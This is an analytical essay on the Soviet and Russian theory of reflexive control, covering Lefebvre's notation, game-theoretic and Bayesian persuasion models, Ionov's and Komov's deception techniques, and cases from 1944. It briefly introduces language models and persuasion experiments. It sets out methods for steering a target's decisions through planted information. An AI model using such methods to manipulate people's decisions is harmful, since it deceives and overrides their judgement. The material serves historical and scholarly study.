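# Reflexive Control and the State Use of Persuasive AI

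## What reflexive control is and where it came from

Reflexive control is a Soviet and Russian theory of how one side in a conflict can lead the other to reason its way to a decision that the first side picked in advance. Soviet military researchers developed it from the early 1960s, and Russian officers were still publishing on it in the late 2010s. Western analysts have studied it since the 1980s, at first as a guide to Soviet military thinking and later as an explanation for Russian influence on foreign politics.

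A Second World War case that predates the theory illustrates the idea. In the summer of 1944 the Red Army was preparing Operation Bagration, a major offensive in Belarus. German commanders expected the main attack farther south. The Soviet side left large armoured forces in Ukraine, which matched that expectation, and hid its build-up in Belarus. According to Wadenstrom's *When Russia Deceived Itself*, the German leadership still had much of its mobile reserve in the south when the attack came. Keeping the reserve there was sensible given what the German commanders believed, and it was what the Soviet command needed them to do.

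The mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre (1936–2020) named the theory of reflexive control and defined reflexive control as a process in which one opponent transfers to another the grounds for making decisions. *В.А. Лефевру — 80*, a birthday tribute by his co-author (Smolyan, 2016), dates that definition to the mid-1960s. The grounds are the beliefs about the situation, the goals and the rules of choice that the target uses to decide what to do. "Reflexive" refers to reflection, not to a knee-jerk reflex. Each side has a picture of how the other side thinks, and that picture may include the other side's picture of it.

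English-language writers mostly use a longer definition, in which reflexive control means conveying "specially prepared information" to a partner or opponent to incline him to voluntarily make a predetermined decision. This definition appears in Chotikul's *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (1986), a study for the US military, and almost word for word in Thomas's *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004), the article through which many Western readers know the subject. Chotikul took it from a report that Lefebvre wrote in the United States in 1984, so both definitions come from Lefebvre.

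The two definitions differ slightly, though. Under the short one, a commander who feeds a rival a false report has transferred grounds for a decision, whatever the rival then does. The longer one also requires that the sender had a particular decision in mind and that the target made it voluntarily. It is more useful because it gives historians three things to look for: a decision the sender wanted beforehand, information sent to produce it, and a target who would have decided otherwise without that information. Historians cannot infer these just because an outcome suited Moscow.

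The target acts "voluntarily" only in the sense that nobody makes the decision for him. Russian military authors count threats and even blackmail among the methods, since a target also takes threats into account when deciding what to do.

### The filter

Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian officer whose 1995 article Thomas summarises, wrote that a commander bases decisions on an idea of the situation rather than directly on incoming information. Intelligence reports feed that idea, but it rests on a stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience, which Leonenko called the filter. The commander uses the filter to separate useful information from useless and true from false. In Leonenko's account, the chief task of reflexive control is to find the weak link in the filter and exploit it.

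The weak link might be a source that the staff trusts too much, a favourite doctrine, or a trait of the man in charge. Thomas mentions biographical data, habits and psychological deficiencies as material. The target discards a message that clashes with the filter, however good the forgery, but may accept one that suits it with hardly a check. Chotikul similarly says that plausible information needs some basis in reality and must conform to the enemy's existing assumptions. In 1944 the Soviet side had the easier job of confirming a belief that German commanders already held.

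This is hard for the sender, who has to know a particular person or staff well enough to predict what they will accept and conclude. Thomas (2019) notes in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, a later survey of Russian military writing, that the preparation can go as far as psychological profiles of individual officers.

### Constructive and destructive control

Chotikul distinguishes two types of reflexive control. In constructive control, the sender induces the enemy to make a particular decision that favours the sender. In destructive control, the sender tries to paralyse or neutralise the enemy's decision-making procedures, for instance by flooding a headquarters with contradictory reports.

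Destructive control doesn't fit the longer definition well, because the enemy's decision need not be predetermined, only worse or later. It is also easier for the sender, who has to predict a general's whole line of reasoning to make him move his reserves to a named place, but only has to know roughly what he listens to in order to confuse him. Its success is harder to show, however, because staffs in wartime get confused anyway. Some recent Russian writing tends towards this second type. Thomas quotes the naval author F. Chausov, who in 2017 called reflexive control a technology for disorganising the enemy's cycle of finding, assessing, deciding and striking.

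### Neighbouring terms

Several older and looser terms overlap with reflexive control, and writers on Russia often treat them as synonyms.

Maskirovka is the Russian military practice of concealment, camouflage and deception. It is much older than reflexive control. According to Thomas, the Russian army had a school for it as early as 1904. Maskirovka affects what the enemy sees. In Operation Bagration, Soviet forces used it to hide their divisions in Belarus so that the Germans would keep their reserves in Ukraine, which they did. V. N. Karankevich, a Russian officer, also distinguished the deception from its purpose in a 2006 article that Thomas cites. He argued that the point was less to deceive enemy reconnaissance than to control the person who makes the decisions.

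Karankevich added that the information sent to that person might, under certain conditions, be partly true. Unlike disinformation, reflexive control is defined by a message's purpose rather than its falsity, so a true report, released at the right moment to someone who will draw the intended conclusion, can work as well as a forgery. Martínez Pontijas (2020), in *Reflexive Control*, accordingly treats the concept as much more than disinformation and bases it on the fact that an adversary will always use the information available to reach a decision.

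Propaganda, open or covert, spreads a view among many people. Active measures was the Soviet term for covert political influence, including forgeries, front groups and planted newspaper stories. An agency can use either without trying to influence a particular decision, for example to damage a reputation or keep a quarrel going. King, writing on Soviet and Russian disinformation in American and European politics, describes propaganda and disinformation as tactics for steering an opponent's decisions without the opponent's awareness. That is a fair description of the theory of reflexive control, but it does not mean that every Soviet forgery had this aim.

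The American term closest to reflexive control is perception management. Thomas calls the two close in meaning, but says the aim in the Russian theory is to control a subject, while in the American one it is to manage. This difference in aims doesn't show how often either side succeeded.

### Origins

The theory came out of Soviet cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems. Soviet authorities had rejected cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience, but accepted it by 1956, partly because they wanted to make fewer damaging mistakes in their decisions. Chotikul gives the fullest account of what happened next. In the early 1960s the First Computer Centre of the Ministry of Defence was trying to optimise military decisions, and Lefebvre worked there in a unit under a Colonel Tkachenko. His colleagues were using game theory, the mathematics of choice between opponents. In 1963 Lefebvre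 instead proposed a system with one unit to simulate one's own decisions, a second to simulate the adversary's, and a third to decide.

He met an objection based on the principle of guaranteed results. Under this principle, a commander picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best, so that the plan does not depend on what the enemy decides. In an invented example, a commander can attack by a northern or a southern road, and the enemy can guard only one of them. The numbers are the value of each result to the attacker.

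| | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 3 | 5 |
| Attack south | 9 | 1 |

Attacking north yields at least 3 and attacking south at least 1, so under the rule the attacker chooses north. (Choosing the road at random, with an 80% chance of north, would raise the guaranteed average to 4.2.) Suppose the attacker can make the enemy believe the attack will come from the north. The enemy's best reply is to guard the north, which would hold the attacker to 3 instead of 5. The attacker then goes south and gets 9.

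Lefebvre replied to his critics that the adversary also decides from information about the terrain, the troops and their fighting ability. If the other side can shift the flow of that information, he argued, the adversary will calculate correctly and reach a decision that is optimal for the other side. The critics also had a point, since an enemy who sees through the deception guards the south and leaves the attacker with a result of 1. Chausov later proposed measuring this risk as the gap between the result an operation guarantees and the result its commander projects, a measure Thomas reproduces. In the example, those results are 3 and 9.

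Lefebvre then developed an algebra for such reasoning and set it out in the books *Conflicting Structures* (1967) and *Algebra of Conflict* (1968), the latter written with Smolyan. According to Chotikul, a KGB officer named Panov issued a classified report on the work in 1968, and the subject soon became secret. Lefebvre emigrated to the United States in 1974 and worked at the University of California, Irvine.

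The theory may have been less secret than Chotikul suggests. Chotikul's source for the classification is Lefebvre, who by then was anxious for Americans to take the theory seriously, and the study dates it inconsistently. One passage puts it shortly after Panov's report, another within "the past few years" before 1986. Much of the theory was also public. Smolyan's list of publications shows *Conflicting Structures* republished in 1973, and Semenov records that Lefebvre defended the country's first dissertation on reflexion at Moscow State University in 1971. Perhaps the secrecy covered the military applications but not the mathematics. It is also unclear how far the idea had spread in the army. Chotikul describes it as well known among Soviet officers, but Thomas reports that General M. D. Ionov, who began writing about it in the 1970s, found few listeners and had to speak of "control of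 the enemy" because no Soviet military encyclopedia contained the term "reflexive control".

Thomas divides the history of reflexive control into four periods: a research period from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, a period of practical orientation until the early 1990s, a psychological and pedagogical period until the mid-1990s, and a psycho-social period that began in the late 1990s. The Russian journal *Reflexive Processes and Control* first appeared in February 2001. Its editorial council included a member of the government's communications intelligence agency and an official of the Russian SecurityCouncil, but also a Canadian and two Americans. Its editor, Vladimir Lepsky, hoped the field would help Russia and the United States limit their confrontation. In 2019, Thomas was unsure whether the journal still existed.

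Writers now disagree about how much the term covers. In the polemical article *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, Saíz Lasheras (2025) criticizes Western authors for grouping it with "hybrid war", a label for mixed military and non-military pressure, although the Russian debate on hybrid war does not mention it. Saíz Lasheras sees reflexive control as a modelling tool akin to game theory, suited to bounded situations but useless at the scale of whole societies. Thomas (2019) applies the term much more broadly. His survey lists about twenty uses, including arms negotiations, nuclear deterrence, the publication of military doctrine, and a 2012 email that tricked supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny into opening a virus. Almost any trick would qualify under so broad a definition. But Saíz Lasheras defines the term too narrowly, because the Russian officers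 Thomas quotes clearly meant the theory to be used against real commanders.

### Decision-makers and publics

Those commanders are the theory's intended target. In Lefebvre's model, an adversary has a picture of the situation, a goal and a method of choosing, and then acts. A general, a head of government or a small staff fits that description. Thomas concludes from the Russian literature that influencing decision-makers is clearly the main purpose of reflexive control.

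Reflexive control was linked to the public later, and less clearly. A 2011 Russian Defence Ministry document, which Thomas quotes, defines information war as including both mass psychological campaigns against a population and forcing a state to make decisions in its opponents' interests. Thomas identifies only the second with reflexive control. A campaign against a population can influence state decisions when voters push their government towards something a foreign state wants, but that link needs its own evidence.

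A public consists of millions of people, each with their own filter, and has no single decision to make. An operation aimed at a public might shift the average response or sway a few voters in a close vote, and researchers can measure these effects with surveys and experiments. They can't run a controlled trial on a war cabinet, so the evidence on decision-makers comes mostly from archives, memoirs and the claims of interested parties.

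### Language models and persuasion experiments

Lefebvre's 1963 proposal included a machine to simulate the adversary. The present interest in AI concerns both that task and wording the reasons for a decision so that a given person will accept them.

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces text by making these predictions repeatedly. Developers then train the model further, using example answers and scores for good and bad replies, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. This stage is called post-training, and developers can also use it for a narrower goal, such as changing people's minds. Conversational AI is a system that uses such a model to exchange messages with a person and adapts its replies to what the person writes.

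Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether such a system persuades. They randomly assign some participants to talk with the system about a political question and others to a comparison group that talks about something unrelated, then ask everyone for their opinion on the question. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the conversation they had. If agreement with a policy averages 58 on a 100-point scale in the first group and 54 in the comparison group, the persuasion effect is 4 points. This is an average over people who agreed to take part, measured when the researchers asked, and it can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

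## Lefebvre's model of reasoning about an opponent's reasoning

A commander who wants to give an opponent the grounds for a decision has to distinguish the situation itself, his own view of it, the opponent's view of it, and what the opponent thinks his view is. Lefebvre developed an algebraic notation for these in the 1960s, and an English version of his book appeared in 1977 as *The Structure of Awareness*. *Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems* (Nardelli and Kühnlenz, 2017) restates the algebra clearly, although it is about household appliances that help to steady an electricity grid. It quotes Lefebvre's opening image of a pencil falling in a room of distorting mirrors. Every mirror reflects the fall and the other mirrors' reflections of it, so the distortions accumulate.

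### The notation

T stands for the situation itself, such as two armies and the roads between them. X and Y are the opponents. Tx is X's picture of the situation, and Ty is Y's. Each further letter adds a layer, so Txy is Y's picture of X's picture. The last letter names whoever holds the picture, so the terms are read from right to left.

In Operation Bagration, let X be the Soviet command and Y the German command. T includes the armour hidden in Belarus. Ty is the German picture, in which the main attack comes farther south, and Tyx is the Soviet estimate of that picture. The Soviet plan depended on Tyx being an accurate estimate of a mistaken Ty.

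Lefebvre represented such pictures as terms in a polynomial. If X and Y both see the situation, T, and know nothing of each other's views, the whole system is T + Tx + Ty, where Tx is X's picture of the situation and Ty is Y's. This factors into T(1 + x + y), and the bracket is called the "structure of awareness". Nardelli and Kühnlenz add a third observer, Z. If Z sees the situation directly, the bracket becomes (1 + x + y + z). If Z only hears about it from Y, the bracket becomes (1 + x + y + yz). The situation is the same in both cases, but in the second, anyone who deceives Y is likely to deceive Z as well.

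Becoming aware of something corresponds to a multiplication. Start with T alone. When X takes note of the situation, multiply by (1 + x), which gives T + Tx. If Y then takes note of everything, including X's picture, multiply by (1 + y):

(T + Tx)(1 + y) = T + Tx + Ty + Txy

Unlike in school algebra, the order of multiplication matters. Had Y looked first and X second, the last term would be Tyx, X's picture of Y's picture. If X looks first, then Y, then X again, multiplying by a second (1 + x) gives seven different terms. The longest is Txyx, X's picture of Y's picture of X's picture.

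Nardelli and Kühnlenz use poker to show how the longer terms are useful. Four strangers play, and each knows only the rules, the open cards and bets, and their own hand. Player Y deliberately bets aggressively. After a few games, X concludes that Y is an aggressive player, which adds the term Tyx. Y then notices that X has drawn this conclusion, which adds Tyxy. Y can now exploit X's belief, for example by waiting for a strong hand that X will take for another bluff.

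The polynomials record that a picture exists, but not what is in it or whether it is accurate. A Soviet command that had misjudged German expectations in 1944 would have had the same polynomial as the one that judged them correctly. The notation is useful for keeping track of these pictures, but nobody can derive a decision from it alone.

### From pictures to decisions

To produce decisions, Lefebvre needed the three-part system he had proposed in 1963, with one unit to simulate oneself, one to simulate the adversary, and one to decide. According to Chotikul, in 1964 he extended the letters from the situation to the elements of a decision: a map of the situation, a goal, a doctrine, and the decision itself. The doctrine is the rule a commander uses to get from the map and goal to a decision. X has a map, a goal and a doctrine, and a picture of Y's.

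The two-road example from the early debate shows how the units could work together. If the enemy guards the north, going north is worth 3 to the attacker and going south is worth 9. If the enemy guards the south, the values are 5 and 1. The adversary unit contains the enemy's map (signs of an attack in the north), his goal (to hold the attacker to the lowest value) and his doctrine (to guard the road he expects the attacker to use). It returns the decision "guard north". Another unit simulates the attacker's own side and returns the road that side would choose by habit, which is useful because the enemy may be predicting that choice. The deciding unit then compares 3 with 9 and picks the southern road.

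This prediction becomes reflexive control when the attacker works backwards from the desired decision, "guard north", to a map that would lead the enemy to make it by following their own doctrine, and then arranges for the enemy to have that map. This all depends on the adversary unit, and researchers have recently tried using language models for that role.

### Rank of reflection

The number of layers a party takes into account is its rank of reflection. Leonenko called this the degree of reflex, which Thomas explains with two opponents, A and B. If A acts without considering B's behaviour, A's degree is 0. If A predicts B's behaviour but assumes that B is not predicting A's, A's degree is 1. If B has degree 1 and A allows for that, A's degree is 2, and so on.

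Both Chotikul and Thomas report the Soviet and Russian view that the side with the higher rank has the advantage. The two-road example shows that this isn't quite right. Suppose an attacker of degree 0 follows the safe rule and goes north. A defender of degree 1 expects that and guards the north. An attacker of degree 2 foresees this and goes south, a defender of degree 3 foresees that in turn and guards the south, and an attacker of degree 4 goes north again. The values to the attacker are:

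| | Defender of degree 1 (guards north) | Defender of degree 3 (guards south) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker of degree 0 (goes north) | 3 | 5 |
| Attacker of degree 2 (goes south) | 9 | 1 |
| Attacker of degree 4 (goes north) | 3 | 5 |

The attacker of degree 2 gets a payoff of 9 against a defender of degree 1. The attacker of degree 4 gets only 3 against the same defender, no better than an attacker who doesn't reflect at all, because he attributes to the defender reasoning that never took place. The advantage comes from knowing the opponent's degree and reasoning one step beyond it. A high degree is useful only because someone who can reason to degree 4 can also choose to stop at degree 2.

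Lefebvre also assigned ranks to entire countries. When Chotikul asked him, he put American society at 0 and Soviet society at 1 and rising. These were opinions rather than measurements. A rank describes how someone reasons about a particular opponent, so it is unclear what it would mean for a society of 200 million people.

### What the sender can transfer

The elements of a decision and the layers of awareness together give a list of places where a sender can intervene. The American analyst Clifford Reid compiled such a list from Soviet sources in 1987, and Thomas reproduces it. A few of the examples below, such as the basketball feint and the feigned weakness, come from that list, and the rest are invented.

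| What the sender transfers or controls | Example |
|---|---|
| An image of the situation | Dummy tanks stand beside the northern road. |
| A goal for the opponent | A raid threatens a northern depot, and the defender has to protect it. |
| A goal, by way of an image of the situation | A northern garrison feigns weakness, and the defender decides to capture it. |
| An image of the sender's own view of the situation | The defender intercepts a staged report in which the attacker's engineers call the southern road impassable. |
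| An image of the sender's own goal | A basketball player feints left and goes right. |
| An image of the sender's own doctrine | The attacker opens several small attacks with a long bombardment, then launches the main one without it. |
| An image of the sender's own view, from which the opponent deduces a goal | Staged messages treat a northern bridge as vital, and the defender resolves to hold it. |
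| A fight between two others | A third state warns each of two rivals that the other is mobilising. |
| An opponent who is himself using reflexive control | The attacker pretends to believe the defender's planted report, and the defender relies on the deception. |
| An opponent whose doctrine is game theory | The sender falsifies the values from which the opponent calculates. |

The dummy tanks change Ty, the defender's picture, while the staged engineers' report changes Txy, the defender's picture of the attacker's picture. The report can succeed even if the defender knows that the southern road is open, since he only has to believe that the attacker thinks it is not.

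An opponent who uses game theory is predictable because he follows a fixed rule, even though he looks like the hardest target. In the two-road game, an attacker who follows the safe rule goes north, where he is sure of at least 3. If the defender can convince him that the southern road yields at least 4, he correctly applies the same rule to false numbers and goes south, where the defender is waiting and holds him to 1.

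Chotikul's outline of Lefebvre's own list also has ten entries, but some differ from Reid's. One is giving the opponent a doctrine. A card sharp who deliberately loses the first few hands teaches the other player that raising the stakes pays, then profits when the player applies that rule later. Another is transferring a ready decision, as when an adviser in the sender's pay recommends guarding the northern road. This fits the definition of reflexive control awkwardly, because the target adopts a conclusion without deriving it from any grounds. The list ends with neutralising the opponent's deductions, which is closer to destructive control.

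Chotikul considers the enemy's goals and view of the situation easier to influence than the rest of his decision procedure. That seems plausible, because a few convincing reports can change how the enemy sees the situation, while his doctrine rests on years of training and experience. Chotikul also advises against repeating a technique, since the opponent may work out the method and prepare for it.

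### Control without feedback

Most control depends on feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Heating on a timer doesn't measure the temperature, so it keeps the room comfortable only if whoever set the timer guessed the weather correctly.

Chotikul reports that Soviet researchers had thought any kind of control required feedback, until experiments showed that reflexive control could work without it. The study concludes that the sender can leave feedback out "without adverse results" where it would be difficult or too expensive to organise. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a sender with an accurate model of the target already knows what the target will decide and doesn't need to watch.

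But the model then has to be accurate at every step. Suppose a planted report has an 80% chance of reaching the right officer, a 70% chance that he believes it, and a 70% chance that he draws the intended conclusion. The operation then succeeds about 39% of the time. With feedback, the sender can resend a report by another route if it never arrived, or add a second report if the officer drew the wrong conclusion. Without feedback, the sender can't tell these failures apart or notice that the target has seen through the deception and is playing along. The claim that nothing is lost is therefore too strong. Chotikul's own account is inconsistent on this point, since its conclusion describes reflexive control as a closed control loop that needs no feedback, although feedback is what closes a loop.

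In war, a sender can observe some of an opponent's responses. Aerial reconnaissance can reveal that reserves have moved north, but not why their commander ordered the move. He may have had reasons of his own. In that case, a sender who assumes the message caused the move will trust the same method too much the next time.

### How far a target can be moved

In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow gave the standard analysis of how much a sender can gain when the target knows that the sender is trying to influence it. In their model, called Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to report in each case. The target knows the rule and revises its beliefs correctly after each report.

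Imagine a country with one reserve force, stationed near a southern port. A hostile neighbour may attack in the north, and the country puts the probability at 0.3. It moves the reserves north if that probability reaches 0.5. The sender is a third country that knows whether the northern attack is coming. It wants the port unguarded, so it wants the reserves to move in either case. (The neighbour itself would make a poor sender for this example, because it wouldn't want reserves in the north if it really meant to attack there.)

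If the sender warns only when an attack is coming, the target believes every warning and moves 30% of the time. The sender can do better by mixing in false warnings. Let q be the share of cases without an attack in which it warns anyway. Attacks with a warning then make up 0.3 of all cases and false warnings make up 0.7q, so after a warning the probability of an attack is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This stays at 0.5 or more as long as 0.7q is no larger than 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7, or about 43%. At that limit the sender warns in 0.3 + 0.3 = 60% of cases, and the target moves after every warning.

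No rule can make the target move in more than 60% of cases. The target's beliefs after the reports must average out to its starting belief of 0.3. If it moves in a share m of cases, and puts the probability of an attack at 0.5 or more whenever it moves, then 0.5m can't exceed 0.3, so m can't exceed 0.6.

Now suppose the target thinks the sender gives a false warning in only 10% of the cases without an attack, when the sender actually warns every time. After a warning, the target calculates the probability of an attack as 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 0.81, and moves.

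| False warnings when no attack is coming | What the target thinks that share is | Probability of attack, in the target's view, after a warning | How often the target moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 30% |
| 43% | 43% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.3 | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.81 | 100% |

The rise from 60% to 100% comes entirely from the target's mistaken model of the sender. In every row, the target reasons correctly and starts with a correct estimate of the danger. In Lefebvre's terms, the mistaken model is the target's picture of the sender, which corresponds to the image of the sender's own doctrine in Reid's list.

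The harm to the target also comes from misjudging the sender. Its threshold of 0.5 means that it regards moving needlessly and failing to move as equally bad. If it ignored all warnings and never moved, it would be wrong 30% of the time. Under the 60% rule it is still wrong 30% of the time, because it meets every real attack but also responds to false warnings in 30% of cases. When it misjudges the sender, it is wrong 70% of the time.

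Relying on such a mistake is risky, because if the target learns that the warnings come regardless, it will ignore them and the sender's success will fall from 100% to 0. The target could find out just by counting warnings. Under its own model, it should receive a warning in 37% of cases, so it would expect three in a row only about 5% of the time, and ten in a row about once in 21,000 runs. This supports Chotikul's advice against repetition. Even the 60% assumes that the sender can bind itself to the rule, which is rarely possible between enemies. A sender free to break the rule would always want to warn, and a target that foresaw this would ignore the warnings.

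### Later reflexive games

The Russian mathematicians Dmitry Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili modeled the layers of awareness as games with a definite solution. Schumann's *Probabilities on Streams and Reflexive Games* (2014) credits them with developing the mathematics for Lefebvre's early ideas. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018), a survey, separates two kinds of reasoning that Lefebvre's letter notation does not distinguish. Informational reflexion is reasoning about the facts and what others believe about them, while strategic reflexion is reasoning about the rules by which others choose.

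For informational reflexion, they write θ for an uncertain fact, θ₁ for what player 1 believes about it, and θ₁₂ for what player 1 thinks player 2 believes. Their indices run from left to right, the opposite of Lefebvre's. Player 1's image of player 2 is a "phantom agent", who exists only in player 1's mind but affects what player 1 does. An informational equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player, real or phantom, does the best they can given their beliefs.

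In the two-road example, suppose the uncertain fact is whether the southern road is passable. A planted report has convinced the defender that it isn't, and that the attacker thinks so too. The defender is then playing against an imagined attacker who can only go north, so he guards the north. The real attacker knows that the road is open and knows what the defender believes, so he goes south for a payoff of 9. All three players, including the imagined one, choose sensibly given their beliefs. Lefebvre's polynomial for this situation would list the pictures involved, but the equilibrium also gives the decisions.

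Novikov and colleagues review models of strategic reflexion that economists have fitted to people's behaviour in experiments. In the level-k model, a player of rank 0 chooses at random, a player of rank 1 gives the best reply to random play, a player of rank 2 gives the best reply to rank 1, and so on. In the two-road game, a defender of rank 1 faces an attacker who picks roads at random. He concedes 6 on average by guarding the north and 3 by guarding the south, so he guards the south, and the attacker of rank 2 goes north. On Leonenko's scale, which starts from the safe rule instead of random play, the attacker of degree 2 went south. The two attackers reason to the same depth but take opposite roads, only because they start from different assumptions about what an unreflective opponent does.

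Another model in the survey allows for mistakes. Under quantal response, a player chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the option's expected value to the player and λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in value. People therefore err more often when the options are close in value. For example, a defender who fully believes that the attack will come in the north expects to concede 3 if he guards the north and 5 if he guards the south. With λ at 0.5, he guards the north about 73% of the time. An attacker who relies on the planted belief and goes south then gets about 6.8 on average instead of 9. So a target can accept all the grounds the sender supplies and still fail to make the predetermined decision.

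Lefebvre took a different direction, describing his theory in the abstract of *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory* (1998) as one for predicting what agents really choose, rather than what they should choose. He also changed what he meant by "polynomial". Tarasenko (2015) explains in *Socializing Autonomous Units with the Reflexive Game Theory and Resonate-and-Fire neurons* that the later polynomials describe alliances and conflicts within a group, unlike the early ones, which describe layers of awareness. Schumann considers the later work inferior because it ignores the levels of reflexion and treats people as automata with fixed reactions, whereas a real person's judgement varies with mood and with who is talking.

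### What the sender has to know

Schumann's criticism of the later models applies in part to the early one. Every calculation above started from known values and beliefs. Novikov and colleagues likewise define a reflexive game by its players, their possible actions, their utility functions (the value each outcome has for each player) and their full structure of beliefs. The modeller must specify all of these before solving the game, but a staff planning an operation against a foreign general has to guess most of them.

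Small errors in these guesses can make the plan fail. In the port example, the deceived target reached a probability of 0.81 and moved. If its commanders think an empty port so dangerous that they require a probability of 0.85, they never move, however many warnings they get. They also never move if they start out thinking a northern attack very unlikely. With a starting belief of 0.08 instead of 0.3, a warning raises the probability only to about 0.47.

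The number of beliefs a sender must know also grows quickly with the number of people involved. Between two players, each layer adds two beliefs. In a cabinet of five, there are 5 beliefs about the situation, 20 about a colleague's belief, and 80 in the next layer, not counting people's beliefs about their own beliefs. A sender who wants to follow the cabinet's reasoning about a single fact through three layers has to get 105 beliefs right.

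Higher ranks also increase the chance of error because each layer depends on the one below. If a sender has an 80% chance of judging each layer correctly, given that the previous ones are correct, then the chance of getting two layers right is 64%, and three layers only 51%. There is little experimental reason to go further, since level-k models usually stop at rank 2. A plan that needs only Tyx, what the target already expects, gives the sender the fewest layers to misjudge.

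## Military techniques and the cases offered as proof

Lefebvre's model lists what a sender could change in an opponent's reasoning, but a staff officer also needs to know how to change it. Major General M. D. Ionov published a checklist for commanders in the Russian journal *Military Thought* in 1995, and Colonel S. A. Komov, a prolific writer on information warfare, published his own list in 1997. Thomas reproduces both lists.

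### Ionov's four methods

Ionov named four methods: pressure, false information, interference with the enemy's decision procedure, and changing the time available for a decision.

Pressure includes shows of force, ultimatums, weapons tests and raised alert levels, but also mercy towards an enemy's ally that has stopped fighting, which gives other allies a reason to stop too. It also includes what Ionov called threats of risk, in which one side draws attention to its own irrational behaviour, or hands power to someone irresponsible, so the opponent has to allow for a reckless response.

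Ionov listed mock installations, a show of weakness in a strong place, and documents lost on purpose under the heading of false information. The heading also includes some items that aren't false, such as leaving an encircled enemy a way out. The escape route is real, and an enemy who takes it abandons the position.

A side can interfere with the enemy's decision procedure by repeating a routine until the enemy takes it for granted, publishing a distorted version of its own doctrine, or striking command posts and key figures. A strike on a command post is destructive control because it gives nobody grounds for a decision.

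A sender can shorten the time the enemy has to decide, for example by attacking unexpectedly. Ionov thought information about a similar past conflict could also hurry the enemy, who might then settle for the obvious answer.

Komov's eleven techniques mostly fit under these methods, although he did not sort them this way and several could go in two rows.

| Ionov's method | Komov's techniques |
|---|---|
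| Pressure | Deterrence (an impression of insurmountable superiority); paralysis (an apparent threat to a vital interest or weak spot) |
| False information | Distraction (a real or imaginary threat to the flank or rear); deception (a threat that makes the enemy shift forces before the battle); pacification (an offensive disguised as training); exhaustion (useless operations that use up the enemy's resources); provocation (a lure into action that helps the sender) |
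| Interference with the decision procedure | Overload (a flood of messages, many of them contradictory); division (reasons to act against one's own coalition); suggestion (legal, moral or ideological material); "pressure", by which Komov meant discrediting a government before its people |
| Changing the time available | None of its own, though pacification delays a response and overload slows it down |

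Ionov thought control was more likely to succeed if the sender already knew the enemy's plan. He also warned that the enemy may discover the attempt and counter it, and that advances in weapons and especially reconnaissance make discovery more likely. A dummy tank that fooled a pilot in 1944 may not fool a drone operator with a thermal camera. Better sensors don't always expose the deception, though. Thomas notes that Yugoslav forces in Kosovo deceived NATO's sensors and drew its fire onto decoys.

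### Three questions about any case

Ionov's list is so broad that it includes forming coalitions and officially declaring war, so a historian who goes down it can find reflexive control in any conflict. The longer definition of reflexive control is stricter, and its three requirements can serve as questions:

1. Did the sender fix the wanted decision beforehand?
2. Did the message reach the person who decided?
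3. Would that person have decided differently without it?

Plans and orders written before the event can show what the sender wanted, and intercepted messages and captured staff papers can show what reached the decision-maker. It is much harder to establish what would have happened without the message. The best available evidence is usually that a commander gave an order, received the message and then reversed the order.

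### Two deceptions of 1944

The planners of Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception plan for the Normandy landings, decided well beforehand that they wanted the German Fifteenth Army to stay near Calais even after the landings had begun. They invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton, which double agents described to German intelligence. On 9 June 1944, three days after the landings, the double agent Juan Pujol García, code-named Garbo, reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. His report reached Hitler's headquarters. The next day the German high command halted the 1st SS Panzer Division, which had orders to leave Belgium for Normandy. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel told interrogators after the war that Garbo's report was almost certainly the reason for the halt.

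Some doubt remains even about Fortitude, because German commanders had long expected a landing near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and other reports pointed the same way. The Allies could also see which parts of the story the Germans believed, because British codebreakers were reading German messages. Few senders have that advantage. Fortitude therefore doesn't support the Soviet claim that a sender can do without feedback.

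The evidence is weaker for the Soviet deception before Operation Bagration, the offensive in Belarus that began two weeks after the Normandy landings. The intent to deceive is documented, since in May 1944 the Soviet high command ordered the 3rd Ukrainian Front, far to the south, to simulate a concentration of eight or nine divisions with tanks and artillery. German intelligence predicted a main attack in the south, and the German high command moved a panzer corps from the army group in Belarus to the army group to its south.

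But the Germans also had good reasons to expect an attack in the south. Soviet forces had advanced a long way in Ukraine that spring and kept real tank armies there. The German staff might have sent the panzer corps south even if they had seen no dummy tanks. The concealment in Belarus probably mattered more than the display in the south, because German commanders would have had a strong reason to keep their tanks in Belarus if they had seen the size of the build-up there.

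Both operations took place about twenty years before Lefebvre defined reflexive control. According to Thomas, Leonenko accepted that opposing sides had long practised it intuitively. The 1944 cases therefore show that a sender can sometimes steer an enemy command, but not that the theory makes anyone better at it.

### Missiles on parade

Thomas cites a 1999 Moscow newspaper article about the Soviet parades of fake intercontinental missiles, an example from the years after Lefebvre began his work. According to the article, Soviet authorities built dummies with huge warheads because they knew that foreign attachés attended the parades and reported on them in detail. They also planted supporting evidence for Western intelligence to find. The ultimate aim was to lead foreign scientists into a dead end when they tried to copy the technology.

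The display certainly reached Western intelligence. *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (David, 2018) describes how US attachés in Moscow developed their own film and that of their British, Canadian and French colleagues right after a parade, and couriers took it to the United States within days. One product was *SCROOGE Missile Moscow Parade 7 November 1965* (1966), a US photographic report on a weapon Western observers had not seen before. Soviet sources described it as a mobile solid-fuel missile.

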